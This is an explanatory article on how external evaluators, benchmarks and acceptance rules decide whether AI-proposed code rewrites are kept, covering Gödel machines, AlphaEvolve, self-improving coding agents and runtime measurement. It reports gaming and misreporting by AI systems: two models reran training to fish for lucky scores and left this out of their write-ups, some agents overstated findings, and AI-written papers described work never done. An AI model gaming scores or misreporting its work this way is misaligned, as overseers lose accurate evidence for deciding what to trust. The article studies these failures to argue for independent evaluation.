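# External evaluation of AI-proposed code rewrites with runtime benchmarks and tests

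## What does it mean to let a measurement decide whether a model's rewrite is kept?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write and edit computer programs. A model may revise the code that lets it act as an agent (a system that carries out a task on a computer over many steps), the code that trains or runs models like it, or a tool it wrote earlier. Developers often use a separate program, rather than the model, to decide which revisions to keep. This program runs the revised code, records its running time, memory use or test results, and keeps or discards the revision by a fixed rule.

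### The loop

A *proposer*, meaning the model together with its prompts and search procedure, writes a changed version of a program, the *candidate* or *rewrite*. An *evaluator*, meaning code and machines that the proposer does not control, runs the candidate and measures it. An *acceptance rule*, or gate, then turns the measurements into a decision. Either the candidate replaces the *incumbent*, the version in use until then, or the incumbent stays and the candidate goes. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of the field, write this last step as a formula. If Aₜ stands for the version in use at round t and C for the candidate, then in simplified notation

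Aₜ₊₁ = C if the rule accepts C, and Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ otherwise.

If the measurements are exact and a rewrite is kept only when it improves the measured quantity, that quantity never gets worse from one round to the next. A model that is right once in fifty attempts is therefore still useful, since the other forty-nine waste only computing time.

Repeated runs of the same program give different figures, which engineers call measurement noise. Eventually, a lucky run will get a rewrite accepted even though it is no better than the current program, or is worse. Such a *false acceptance* can do lasting harm, because the next rewrite is then compared with the inferior program. Any property that nobody measures can also get worse with each round.

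### Which programs are a model's own

The first kind is the *scaffold*, the code around a model that prompts it, runs its actions and keeps its records. Many papers call it a harness. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a very simple scaffold that had one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. They had the agent rewrite this scaffold while the underlying model stayed fixed. A change to the scaffold affects everything the agent does afterwards, including its next attempt to rewrite itself.

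Agents at the large laboratories also already write code that trains models or serves them (runs finished models for users), with mixed results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded without help on 25% of tasks that involved writing code for serving models and 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. A better training program improves the next model or lowers the electricity bill, but it doesn't improve the model that proposed it.

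Finally, a model can rewrite programs that it wrote earlier. Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that wrote and repeatedly rewrote its own solver for a packing puzzle. The goal is to place 27 circles in a square, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The agent reached 2.685978684198, beating the previous record of 2.685350025228 by about 0.023 percent. A difference that small in running time would be practically impossible to establish, but this one is beyond dispute because the solver outputs a list of coordinates that a separate program can check in a fraction of a second. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to trust the solver or even read it. Few programs have output that is this easy to check.

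Zhou and colleagues distinguish changes to an agent from changes to the programs it produces. They place AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding better algorithms, in the second category because making a target program faster doesn't change the agent. A passed test is evidence for the program that passed it, under the conditions of the test, but showing that a changed agent is better requires observing its work on later tasks.

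### Why the model's own verdict is not enough

A model's explanation of why its rewrite is faster is a prediction about what the code will do, even if the explanation is long and draws on both versions of the code and the purpose of the change. When the model does run experiments, it also chooses which of them to report. Asking the model would still take fewer resources than measuring the rewrite independently.

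*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test run in the autumn of 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong baseline with it. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gains, but it also slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared scores at similar wall-clock times (elapsed real time) and excluded what fell outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

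The models' write-ups gave a more favourable picture. Both models had repeated near-identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a better score by luck, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns in passing for some of the metrics, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this is probably reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it is meant to measure, though they leave open how far it reflects intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The explanation hardly matters for deciding what to accept.

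The trick works because, if the noise follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs of the *same* method lies on average about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true level. The agents in Epoch's test took many measurements, but they had no outside party to fix in advance how many runs there would be and which of them would count. Setting those rules is a large part of what an evaluator has to do.

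METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that published accounts of AI's contributions to AI research lean towards successes, so tests with outside checking deserve extra weight. METR ran one such test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, over 82 recorded steps, and six models each tried to improve on a late version. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...*, careful checking showed that the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

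AI agents don't always overstate their results, and some correct themselves without prompting. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that in a twelve-week experiment with 936 research agents, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly withdrew or amended claims before publication, 32 times in all. But when reviewers had only the text of a paper, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the code, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. The reliable corrections came from executing the code and data, which caught flaws that the text-only review had missed.

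Using a second model as judge doesn't settle the matter either. Inc. Russia reports on a Carnegie Mellon trial in which 114 of 135 papers by AI systems failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work that the systems had not done. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and ranked first. Human scientists agreed with its ratings of scientific quality in about two thirds of cases. The failures may well be real, but the ranking is hard to trust.

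### Proof instead of measurement

Requiring proof is a much stricter standard than requiring a good measurement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a self-rewriting program that changes itself only after it has proved that the change is worth making.

The machine's software contains a problem solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, written in formal logic, which describe the hardware and what each instruction costs, the software itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u. In the typical case u is the reward that the machine can expect to collect from now until the end of its life, at time T:

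u = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) ], given the present state and environment.

The searcher works through pairs, each made up of a program that would rewrite the software and a candidate proof. It is looking for a theorem of the form

u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁).

When it finds one, it hands control to the rewriting program, which may overwrite anything in the software, the proof searcher included.

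The right-hand side of that inequality is the value of not switching, which means keeping the current program and continuing to search. That value therefore includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof of the inequality establishes that switching now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber can call the accepted changes globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility function. An ordinary benchmark comparison measures only how two programs perform now, not what later rewrites each might lead to.

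The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements cannot be proved even in principle. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, and with axioms a computer could list, leaves some true statements unprovable, and Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Many more cannot be proved in practice because the proof would take too long. Schmidhuber did not consider this a fatal flaw. He argued that a real machine meets only a limited number of events in its lifetime, and that some cases are easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, the time saved over a long lifetime obviously exceeds the time spent on the switch, whatever the exact utility turns out to be.

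But the easy case takes the factor of two as given. On actual hardware someone has to measure it, and the effects of most rewrites of an agent are much harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues give the example of equipping a coding agent with more tools, such as a program that runs tests. Whether this helps depends on how the model was trained and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms for how a language model will react to a new tool, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the proof and scored each new version on a set of coding problems. Schmidhuber's own design also allows observation in place of proof, to a limited extent. His machine may read part of its memory and enter what it finds there as a theorem, with no derivation, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

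A measurement is weaker evidence that a rewrite is an improvement than the proof a Gödel machine requires. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which Schmidhuber co-wrote, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents with high benchmark scores also produce good successors, and found that the link was weak. The score-based measures that guided two earlier systems had correlations of between 0.27 and 0.44 with an agent's long-run capacity for improvement. Pooling the test results of all an agent's descendants raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.78, but the pooled result is still a measurement standing in for what the Gödel machine would have proved. A Gödel machine can safely keep its proof checker inside the code it rewrites, because any change to the checker must first be proved under the old rules. A system that relies on scores lacks that protection, so its evaluator should be kept outside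 the code it can rewrite.

Measurement is the older tradition. In 1987 Alexia Massalin published the superoptimizer, a program that tried every possible sequence of machine instructions up to a given length to find the shortest one that computed a given function. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, quotes a three-instruction result that few programmers would write. It returns the sign of a number as −1, 0 or 1. The first instruction fills a register with 0, or with −1 if the number is negative. The second negates the number, which sets a one-bit flag unless the number was zero. The third doubles the register and adds the flag, which gives 0 + 1 = 1 for a positive number, 0 + 0 = 0 for zero, and −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative one.

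Massalin's main technique was a quick probabilistic test that discarded wrong sequences. Cox notes that a sequence that passed was usually right, but not guaranteed to be, so a human had to check it. The search also grew exponentially with program length. *ASPLOS* (Torek, 1988), a forum post that reproduces the paper's abstract and results, gives the limit as programs of 12 instructions after several hours on a computer of the time. Researchers in what became known as genetic improvement later worked on longer programs by randomly changing existing source code and keeping the variants that still passed their tests and ran faster.

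Language models replaced the blind proposer with an informed one and left the rest of the scheme much as it was. One drawback is that a model's failure to find an improvement is very weak evidence that none exists. The superoptimizer tried every program within the lengths it searched, so when it found no efficient way to divide by a constant, that counted as evidence that there was none within those lengths.

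### A faster routine for the log

Suppose an agent keeps a log of its actions, and a routine removes duplicate records from that log. The model wrote the routine some months ago and the scaffold runs it, so it is both part of the scaffold and an earlier program of the model's. Now the model proposes a rewrite. The evaluator runs both versions and records the following:

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
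|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Memory | 400 MB | 900 MB |
| Existing tests | pass | pass |

The *speedup* is the incumbent's running time divided by the candidate's. Here it is 10.0 s / 4.0 s = 2.5, written 2.5×. The share of time saved is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%. Both figures describe the same result, but they are worth distinguishing because large speedups sound more impressive than the time they save. Going from 2.5× to 5× would double the speedup but save only another 2 seconds.

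Whether the candidate replaces the incumbent depends on the acceptance rule. A rule that considers only time and requires a gain of at least 10% accepts it. Adding a memory ceiling of 512 MB to that rule rejects it. A third rule multiplies time by memory, roughly as a cloud bill does, and the candidate wins narrowly, with 3,600 megabyte-seconds against the incumbent's 4,000. The measurements are the same in all three cases, so the result depends on how a person has chosen to weigh time against memory. The loop then applies that choice to every later candidate.

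The table shows only that, on one machine and with one log, the candidate finished sooner, used more memory, and gave the expected answers in the cases the tests cover. It doesn't show whether the candidate would take 4.0 seconds again on a busier machine, or how it would behave on a log ten times as long, where memory use could reach 9 GB if it grows in proportion. The model may also have written the tests itself, along with the first version. If no test contains two records that differ only in their time stamp, the new routine could treat such records as duplicates, where the old one kept both, and still pass every test. It would then run faster but delete part of the record of what the agent did.

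## How do existing systems take a rewrite from proposal to acceptance?

The simple loop keeps one current version, and each candidate either replaces it or is discarded. The best-known systems instead store many earlier versions, any of which can be the starting point for the next rewrite. Acceptance then means deciding whether to keep a candidate for further search and, separately, whether to put it to use. The first decision can be lenient because storing a mediocre program takes few resources. Mistakes in the second do real damage, and people take part in that decision at both Google and Anthropic.

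### AlphaEvolve: scoring the program itself

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on programs whose own performance can serve as the score. A person supplies a working program and a function named `evaluate`, and puts comment markers around the blocks of code that the models may rewrite (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Code outside the markers stays fixed and connects the rewritten parts to the evaluator. The starting version can be crude, for example a set of functions that each return a constant.

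The evaluation function runs a candidate and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. If the goal is to find the largest graph with a certain property, the function runs the candidate to get a graph, checks that it has the property, and returns its size. For machine-learning code, the function may have to train and test a model. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate, because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals. Its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions and could run each for at most 20 minutes on one processor. Neither system can handle tasks that need experiments by hand.

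Each round starts from the *program database*, which holds earlier programs and their scores. The system picks one program to change and a few others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. A Gemini model returns a list of edits, each giving the exact passage to remove and its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs `evaluate` on the result, and stores the new program with its scores and output. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many proposals, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produced better ones.

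The feedback to the model therefore consists mostly of code and its scores. In one example, the task is to improve an image classifier. The prompt includes the source code of an earlier program that classified 79.6% of images correctly and of the current one, which reached 86.2%. The model's response adds layers and changes the training method. It also includes a short explanation of why these changes should help, but the explanation does not affect the score.

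Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, are hard to compute. A user can have a separate model call grade each candidate on these qualities, and either add the grade to the other scores or use it to discard candidates. Acceptance then depends on a model's judgment as well as measurements.

Running the full evaluation on every proposal would waste much of the evaluation time on broken code. AlphaEvolve therefore offers an *evaluation cascade*, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which a candidate reaches the next stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones. If a full evaluation takes 100 hours, fully evaluating 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 hours. Adding a six-minute trial that rejects nine in ten would reduce this to 100 hours of trials plus 10,000 hours of full evaluations. But some good candidates fail too early. For example, a matrix routine with a long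 set-up that is faster only on large inputs will look slow on a small one.

A search that always builds on the best stored program can get stuck on a design that can't be improved further. AlphaEvolve's database borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by their characteristics and keeps the best in each cell, so an unusual program competes only with others like it. Island models develop several populations separately, with occasional exchanges between them. When Novikov and colleagues instead gave the model the same starting program every time, results on two mathematical problems were clearly worse. They also found that optimising several scores at once often improved the one they cared about, perhaps because it gave the model more varied examples.

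### Google's results and who checked them

Google used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its computing systems. In two of them, the set-up limited in advance what a rewrite could break.

One was the rule that helps Borg, Google's scheduling system, choose a machine for each incoming job. The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule can waste capacity but can't send a job to an unsuitable machine. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and m the same share for memory. AlphaEvolve's rule is

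score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to the least when c and m are equal. Suppose a job would take 20% of the free processors and 20% of the free memory on machine A, but 50% of the processors and 10% of the memory on machine B. Then A scores −2.4 and B scores −5.8. The rule avoids B because the job would use up its processors much faster than its memory, and memory on a machine with no free processors is useless.

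The evaluator was a simulator that used historical snapshots of Google's workloads. Engineers then tested the winning rule on recent data not used in the search, deployed it on all of Google's machines, and measured again. The measurements confirmed the simulation and showed that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This is the best-supported of the four results because it was measured in actual use. Google preferred the rule to one from a neural network trained by trial and error, partly because engineers can read and debug a few lines of code.

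The other protected case was a *kernel*, a small program that does one heavy computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor or similar chip. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for dividing large matrices into tiles in a kernel used to train Gemini. The rule affects how the chip splits up the work but not the mathematical operation. The evaluator timed candidates on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. Engineers collected matrix sizes from the kernel's users, gave half of them to the search, and kept the other half to test whether the winning rule also worked on sizes the search had not used.

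The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than it was with the rule human experts had designed, and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. Estimates of the human labour saved are less precise. Novikov and colleagues write that days of automated work replaced several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks.

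The remaining two rewrites could have changed what the code or circuit computes, so people checked the final versions. In one, AlphaEvolve rewrote part of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step in transformers, the design behind most language models. It edited low-level code that a compiler had already heavily optimised. The evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speedup for the kernel, and Google DeepMind reports up to 32.5%. The code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

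AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from the design of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. The proposal had to pass separate verification that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google's chip designers validated it before it went into an upcoming chip. Tools used later in the design process independently made the same simplification, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

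Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to customers in July 2026. *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that early users had tried it in logistics, semiconductors, genomics and finance. Customers provide the baseline program, decide how to score candidates, and run the candidates themselves, so the quality of the evaluator depends on them.

Much larger speedups have appeared since 2025, though on code that was easier to improve. Anthropic has an internal test in which a model must make training code run as fast as possible. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3× speedup in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview reached roughly 52× a year later. An experienced researcher needs only four to eight hours to reach 4×, so the starting code left a lot of room for improvement. Experts had already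 tuned the kernel on which AlphaEvolve gained 23%, so that gain isn't comparable with the 52×.

### Scoring an agent by the tasks it solves

When the program being rewritten is an agent's scaffold, its running time matters less than how well the agent works. Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the agents in their Darwin Gödel Machine by the share of tasks they solved on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must make a requested change to an existing Python project, often across several files. Polyglot's tasks cover several programming languages, and most require new code in a single file.

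The *archive* starts with one agent and grows as the system adds its descendants. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. An agent that solves 30% of the tasks and has one working offspring may therefore be more likely to be chosen than an agent that solves 50% and has nine. The chosen agent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature, and then receives that proposal as a programming task on its own code. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't beat its parent.

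This leniency helped produce the best agent on SWE-bench. Two agents in its line of descent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A rule requiring every new agent to improve on its parent would have ended that line in round 4. Zhang and colleagues also tried the system without an archive, so that each rewrite built on the latest version that could still edit code. A poor change then made later improvements harder, and the results were worse.

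Because the full benchmarks are expensive, testing proceeds in stages. Every new agent first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code, and those that pass get 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold as a rule of thumb, based on how much scores varied in preliminary runs.

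Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The changes included an editing tool that could replace a few words instead of a whole file, and a procedure that made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. On Polyglot, the share rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller, presumably because the search had favoured agents that happened to do well on those 50 tasks.

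Part of the improvement carries over to a new model and, less consistently, to a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the starting agent solved 19%. The best SWE-bench agent also reached 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that the system had developed on Polyglot. But the Polyglot agent solved only 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the starting agent.

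Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, included money and time in the score as well. If p is the result on a task, between 0 and 1, the score is

U = 0.5 × p + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s).

The second and third terms can't fall below zero. After 300 seconds, the system stops the agent and halves U. The version with the highest score so far writes the next version.

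An agent that solves a task in two minutes for $2 gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. But an agent that gives up immediately, at no cost, gets 0.5, practically the same as one that solves the task but spends $10 and takes almost the full five minutes. This wasn't a problem in the experiment, where average costs stayed at around $2 per task, but a search can exploit badly chosen weights as easily as a gap in a test.

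The agent initially solved 17% of a fixed random selection of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and peaked at 53% in round 14. Just before that peak, its score fell from 44% in round 12 to 27% in round 13. With only 50 tasks, it is hard to tell whether a bad edit or bad luck caused the drop. In round 9, the score rose from 27% to 47%, plausibly because the agent built a tool that analyses the structure of code to find where a name is defined. Robeyns and colleagues note that the tool may have benefited from their benchmarks being mostly in Python.

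The same method achieved little on difficult mathematics and science questions. The model o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79% on the two question sets, while the complete starting agent, which could pass questions to o3-mini, averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that scaffold components meant to encourage reasoning sometimes interrupted a model that already reasoned well.

The designers of both projects want to know whether a new agent is better at programming, and especially at rewriting itself. They infer this from the tasks it solves, each of which depends on many steps by a model whose answers vary from run to run. Zhang and colleagues call the link between benchmark performance and self-improvement a key assumption. Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between agents' scores and their long-run potential, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

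The scores are also expensive, because an agent must work through dozens of programming problems or more for each one. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. Robeyns and colleagues paid about $7,000 for 15 rounds, or nearly $470 per round.

*Self-Improvement via Fast Tree-search* presents SIFT, a cheaper method in which a language model ranks the proposed patches and only the most promising go through the expensive benchmark. On a subset of SWE-bench Verified, SIFT raised the pass rate of GPT-5-mini by over 11% in fewer than three steps, for $25 in model fees and within 15 hours of processor time. Comparing this with the Darwin Gödel Machine's $22,000 is somewhat unfair, since that system ran for 80 rounds and achieved a much larger gain.

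Using a model to rank patches for testing is much safer than letting it decide which ones to accept. If the model ranks a bad patch too highly, the benchmark can still expose it. Ranking a good patch too low is the more serious error, because nobody will then test it and the mistake will go unnoticed.

### The claude.ai sprint: three thousand changes with human approval

Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* describes how Anthropic's engineers made the claude.ai website and the Claude desktop app about three times faster over two weeks in August 2026, while customers were using them. An internal research version of Claude, roughly comparable to Opus 5.5, looked for the causes of delays, built benchmarks, wrote the fixes and watched each release. The engineers set the goals, made the judgement calls and approved every change, merging more than 3,000 in total.

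The work ran through one Slack channel, which at one point had more than 150 threads in progress. The engineers gave Claude its tasks through Claude Tag. Administrators can view a log of everything Claude has done and who requested each task, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag*.

Claude worked best when it had a specific number to improve. Elapsed time was too noisy for deciding whether to accept a rewrite, so Claude switched to deterministic counts, such as the number of processor instructions executed. On one frequently used path, a 48% cut in instructions reduced the real time by 78%, so the count correctly indicated an improvement but understated its size. It could also overstate a gain, since some instructions take far longer than others.

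After that improvement, an automatic check rejected any change that pushed the instruction count back up. Such a check also applies to changes not aimed at speed, such as new features, which might otherwise gradually erase the gain.

In one case, highlighting a finished block of code could freeze the page for about a second if the reply contained an em dash or a curly quotation mark. A single such character made the browser's JavaScript engine store the whole reply in a different format, which forced the highlighter onto a slower code path. A twenty-line change fixed the problem. A benchmark using only text without these characters would have missed it, however precise its timing.

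The engineers put risky changes behind *feature flags*, switches that turn a piece of code on or off without a new release, and released the riskiest changes to Anthropic's employees first. They added nearly 200 flags and had removed more than half of them by the end. A staged release tests a change again under real conditions and lets engineers undo it quickly. The team says no change caused an incident for customers or had to be rolled back.

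Three thousand changes in two weeks is more than 200 a day, including weekends. Unless the team was large, the engineers can't have spent long on each one, and their approval probably relied heavily on the benchmarks and automatic checks. Claude had also built the benchmarks, so it wrote part of the evaluator for its own changes. Human approval reduces this risk only if somebody examines the benchmarks as carefully as the fixes.

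Elsewhere at Anthropic, people no longer read every change closely. The programmer Simon Willison notes that the team behind Claude Code, the company's coding agent, still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis which found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught in time about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had passed the checks then in place. This finding supports adding automated review to human approval much more strongly than it supports replacing human approval.

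The self-rewriting agents changed their own code without a human approving each change. This is easier to defend for the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents ran in isolated environments and never went into real use, than it would be for a public website.

| System | What the model rewrites | What the evaluator scores | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Marked blocks of a user's program | The program's own speed or results | The user's scoring function during the search; at Google, engineers before use |
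| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Programming tasks solved | An automatic rule: any agent that can still edit code enters the archive |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The agent's scaffold | Tasks solved, cost and time | An automatic rule: the best version so far writes the next |
| SIFT | The agent's scaffold | Tasks solved, for the patches that a model ranks highest | An automatic search, guided by the model's ranking and the benchmark |
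| claude.ai sprint | The code of the website and desktop app | Instruction counts and other benchmarks | An engineer, for every change |

### What kinds of edits raise the score

A better algorithm, luckier constants and a quirk of the evaluator can all produce the same final score, so the score alone doesn't show how a search reached it. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected complete records of 121 runs, each 100 rounds long. The runs came from four systems that propose, score and store programs much as AlphaEvolve does, and covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. A language model labeled every edit with one or more of nine types. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a human annotator's in 74.5% of cases.

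The most common type of edit was tuning, which means changing the numerical constants that control a program. But edits were most likely to raise the score when they added an outside library, made the code more efficient or changed the structure of the algorithm. The result for libraries is the least certain, because only for this type did the model's labels fail the comparison with human labels. Tuning is still useful despite its low success rate, since a new algorithm may need its constants adjusted before it outperforms the old one.

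About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run, and this happened in nearly every run. The best program at the end was typically only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the result. The evaluator still had to run the candidates in those branches, which gave old ideas repeated chances to score well by luck.

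Pelleriti and colleagues also checked whether the gains held up on tests hidden from the search. The programming tasks came from contests with a public score, which guided the search, and private tests, which determine the ranking. Two of the four systems did worse on the private tests for at least 30% of the problems examined, even though their public scores had improved. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, both among the four, improved their public scores on one problem, but in the private tests OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

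## How can running time and memory use be measured reliably?

A program's running time depends on the machine as well as on the code. A processor raises its clock frequency when it is cool and lowers it when it overheats or reaches a power limit. A 20% higher frequency can shorten a 12-second run to 10 seconds. The processor also keeps recently used data in *caches*, small memories that are much faster than main memory, so a program may run faster if its data is still there from the previous run. The first run often includes work that later runs skip, such as loading libraries. Other jobs on the same machine also compete for processor time and memory.

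Running time can depend on details that seem irrelevant. Todd Mytkowicz and colleagues showed in 2009 that a program can become faster or slower when someone changes the total length of its environment variables (settings, such as the user's name, that the operating system passes to every program) or the order in which a build tool joins the compiled files. These changes do not affect what the program computes, but they can shift the addresses of its code or data in memory, which can change how well it uses the caches. The effect was sometimes large enough to reverse the conclusion about whether a compiler setting helped. Repeating the measurement with the same setup does not remove this error, because every run is affected in the same way.

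Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained language models to write fast programs, with rewards based on measured running time. When they timed unchanged programs again on busy training machines, each program's rank among a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentile points on average, enough to take a program from the fastest third to the slowest third. Very short tests made the problem worse. The original tests ran for 0.088 seconds on average, so a 30-millisecond delay added about a third to the measured time. Chambon and colleagues therefore generated larger inputs to make the programs run long enough for real differences to show.

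### Making timings repeatable

The most direct remedy is to fix the clock frequency. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 kernels, locks the company's B200 graphics processors at 1,500 MHz. This removes most speed changes caused by heat and power management, but it also hides the slowdown that a kernel drawing a lot of power may cause on an unlocked chip in normal use.

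Lin and colleagues also clear the cache before every timed run by overwriting a 256 MB block of the processor's memory, and they copy the inputs to new addresses, so that no run benefits from what the previous one left behind. The resulting times can overstate how long a kernel takes in a working model, where it often reads data that another kernel has just written and some of that data is still in the cache.

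Warm-up runs keep one-time setup out of the measured time. SOL-ExecBench makes ten untimed runs, then 50 timed ones, and repeats the procedure three times. This suits a kernel that will run millions of times in one session, but not a short command that starts afresh each time, because loading the command's libraries may take longer than the work itself.

Isolation keeps other programs from interfering with a measurement. In SOL-ExecBench, each candidate runs in its own process, and only one benchmark runs on a graphics processor at a time. Chambon and colleagues moved their timing to a separate cluster that isolated each program. They also tried to predict the cluster's timings from the local ones, but the formulas they fitted to 36,660 pairs of measurements were less accurate than guessing the average, so they couldn't correct the local noise afterwards.

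Even the cluster's speed drifted. Rescaling its timings with one multiplier and one added constant raised the rank correlation between old and new measurements from 0.54 to 0.96. But an isolated machine has unusually little competing work, so a candidate that needs most of the cache may lose its advantage on a production machine running other jobs.

Repeating a measurement reduces random error, and taking the median limits the influence of an occasional very slow run. Neither corrects an error that is the same in every run, such as one caused by an unlucky memory layout. If a program pauses for several seconds in one run out of ten, the median also hides the pause, even though it delays users and adds to electricity use. SOL-ExecBench reports the mean, which includes such pauses but lets one accidental delay distort the result.

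The number of repeats should depend on the candidate, because a faster program is often harder to time. A disturbance of 50 milliseconds adds 0.5% to a 10-second run but 12.5% to a 0.4-second run. In one comparison in *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whole applications, repeated timings typically varied by 3.48% for the original program and 34.06% for an optimised version. Since random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the optimised version would need nearly a hundred times as many runs for the same relative precision. An evaluator that estimates noise only from the original program will therefore overestimate the precision of the candidate's timings.

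Slow drift requires a different remedy, which is to balance the order of the runs. Suppose two identical programs, A and B, run on a machine that is gradually heating up, and four successive runs take 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 seconds. In the order A, A, B, B, program A appears faster by 0.2 seconds on average. In the order A, B, B, A, both average 10.15 seconds. The second order cancels a steady drift, but not an error that affects only one program.

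An evaluator can count the instructions a program executes instead of timing it, as Claude did in the claude.ai sprint. The count barely changes between runs, so it can reveal improvements far too small to time. Chambon and colleagues object that counting instructions moves the measurement away from elapsed time. For example, splitting work across four processor cores may cut the time by more than half without reducing the count.

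A hardware simulator imitates a processor step by step. It can model the caches and estimate running time as well as count instructions. Its results are exactly repeatable, but it runs far more slowly than a real chip, and the accuracy of its estimates depends on how well it models that chip. Instruction counts and simulators are most useful for comparing many similar candidates, with the best one then timed on real hardware before use.

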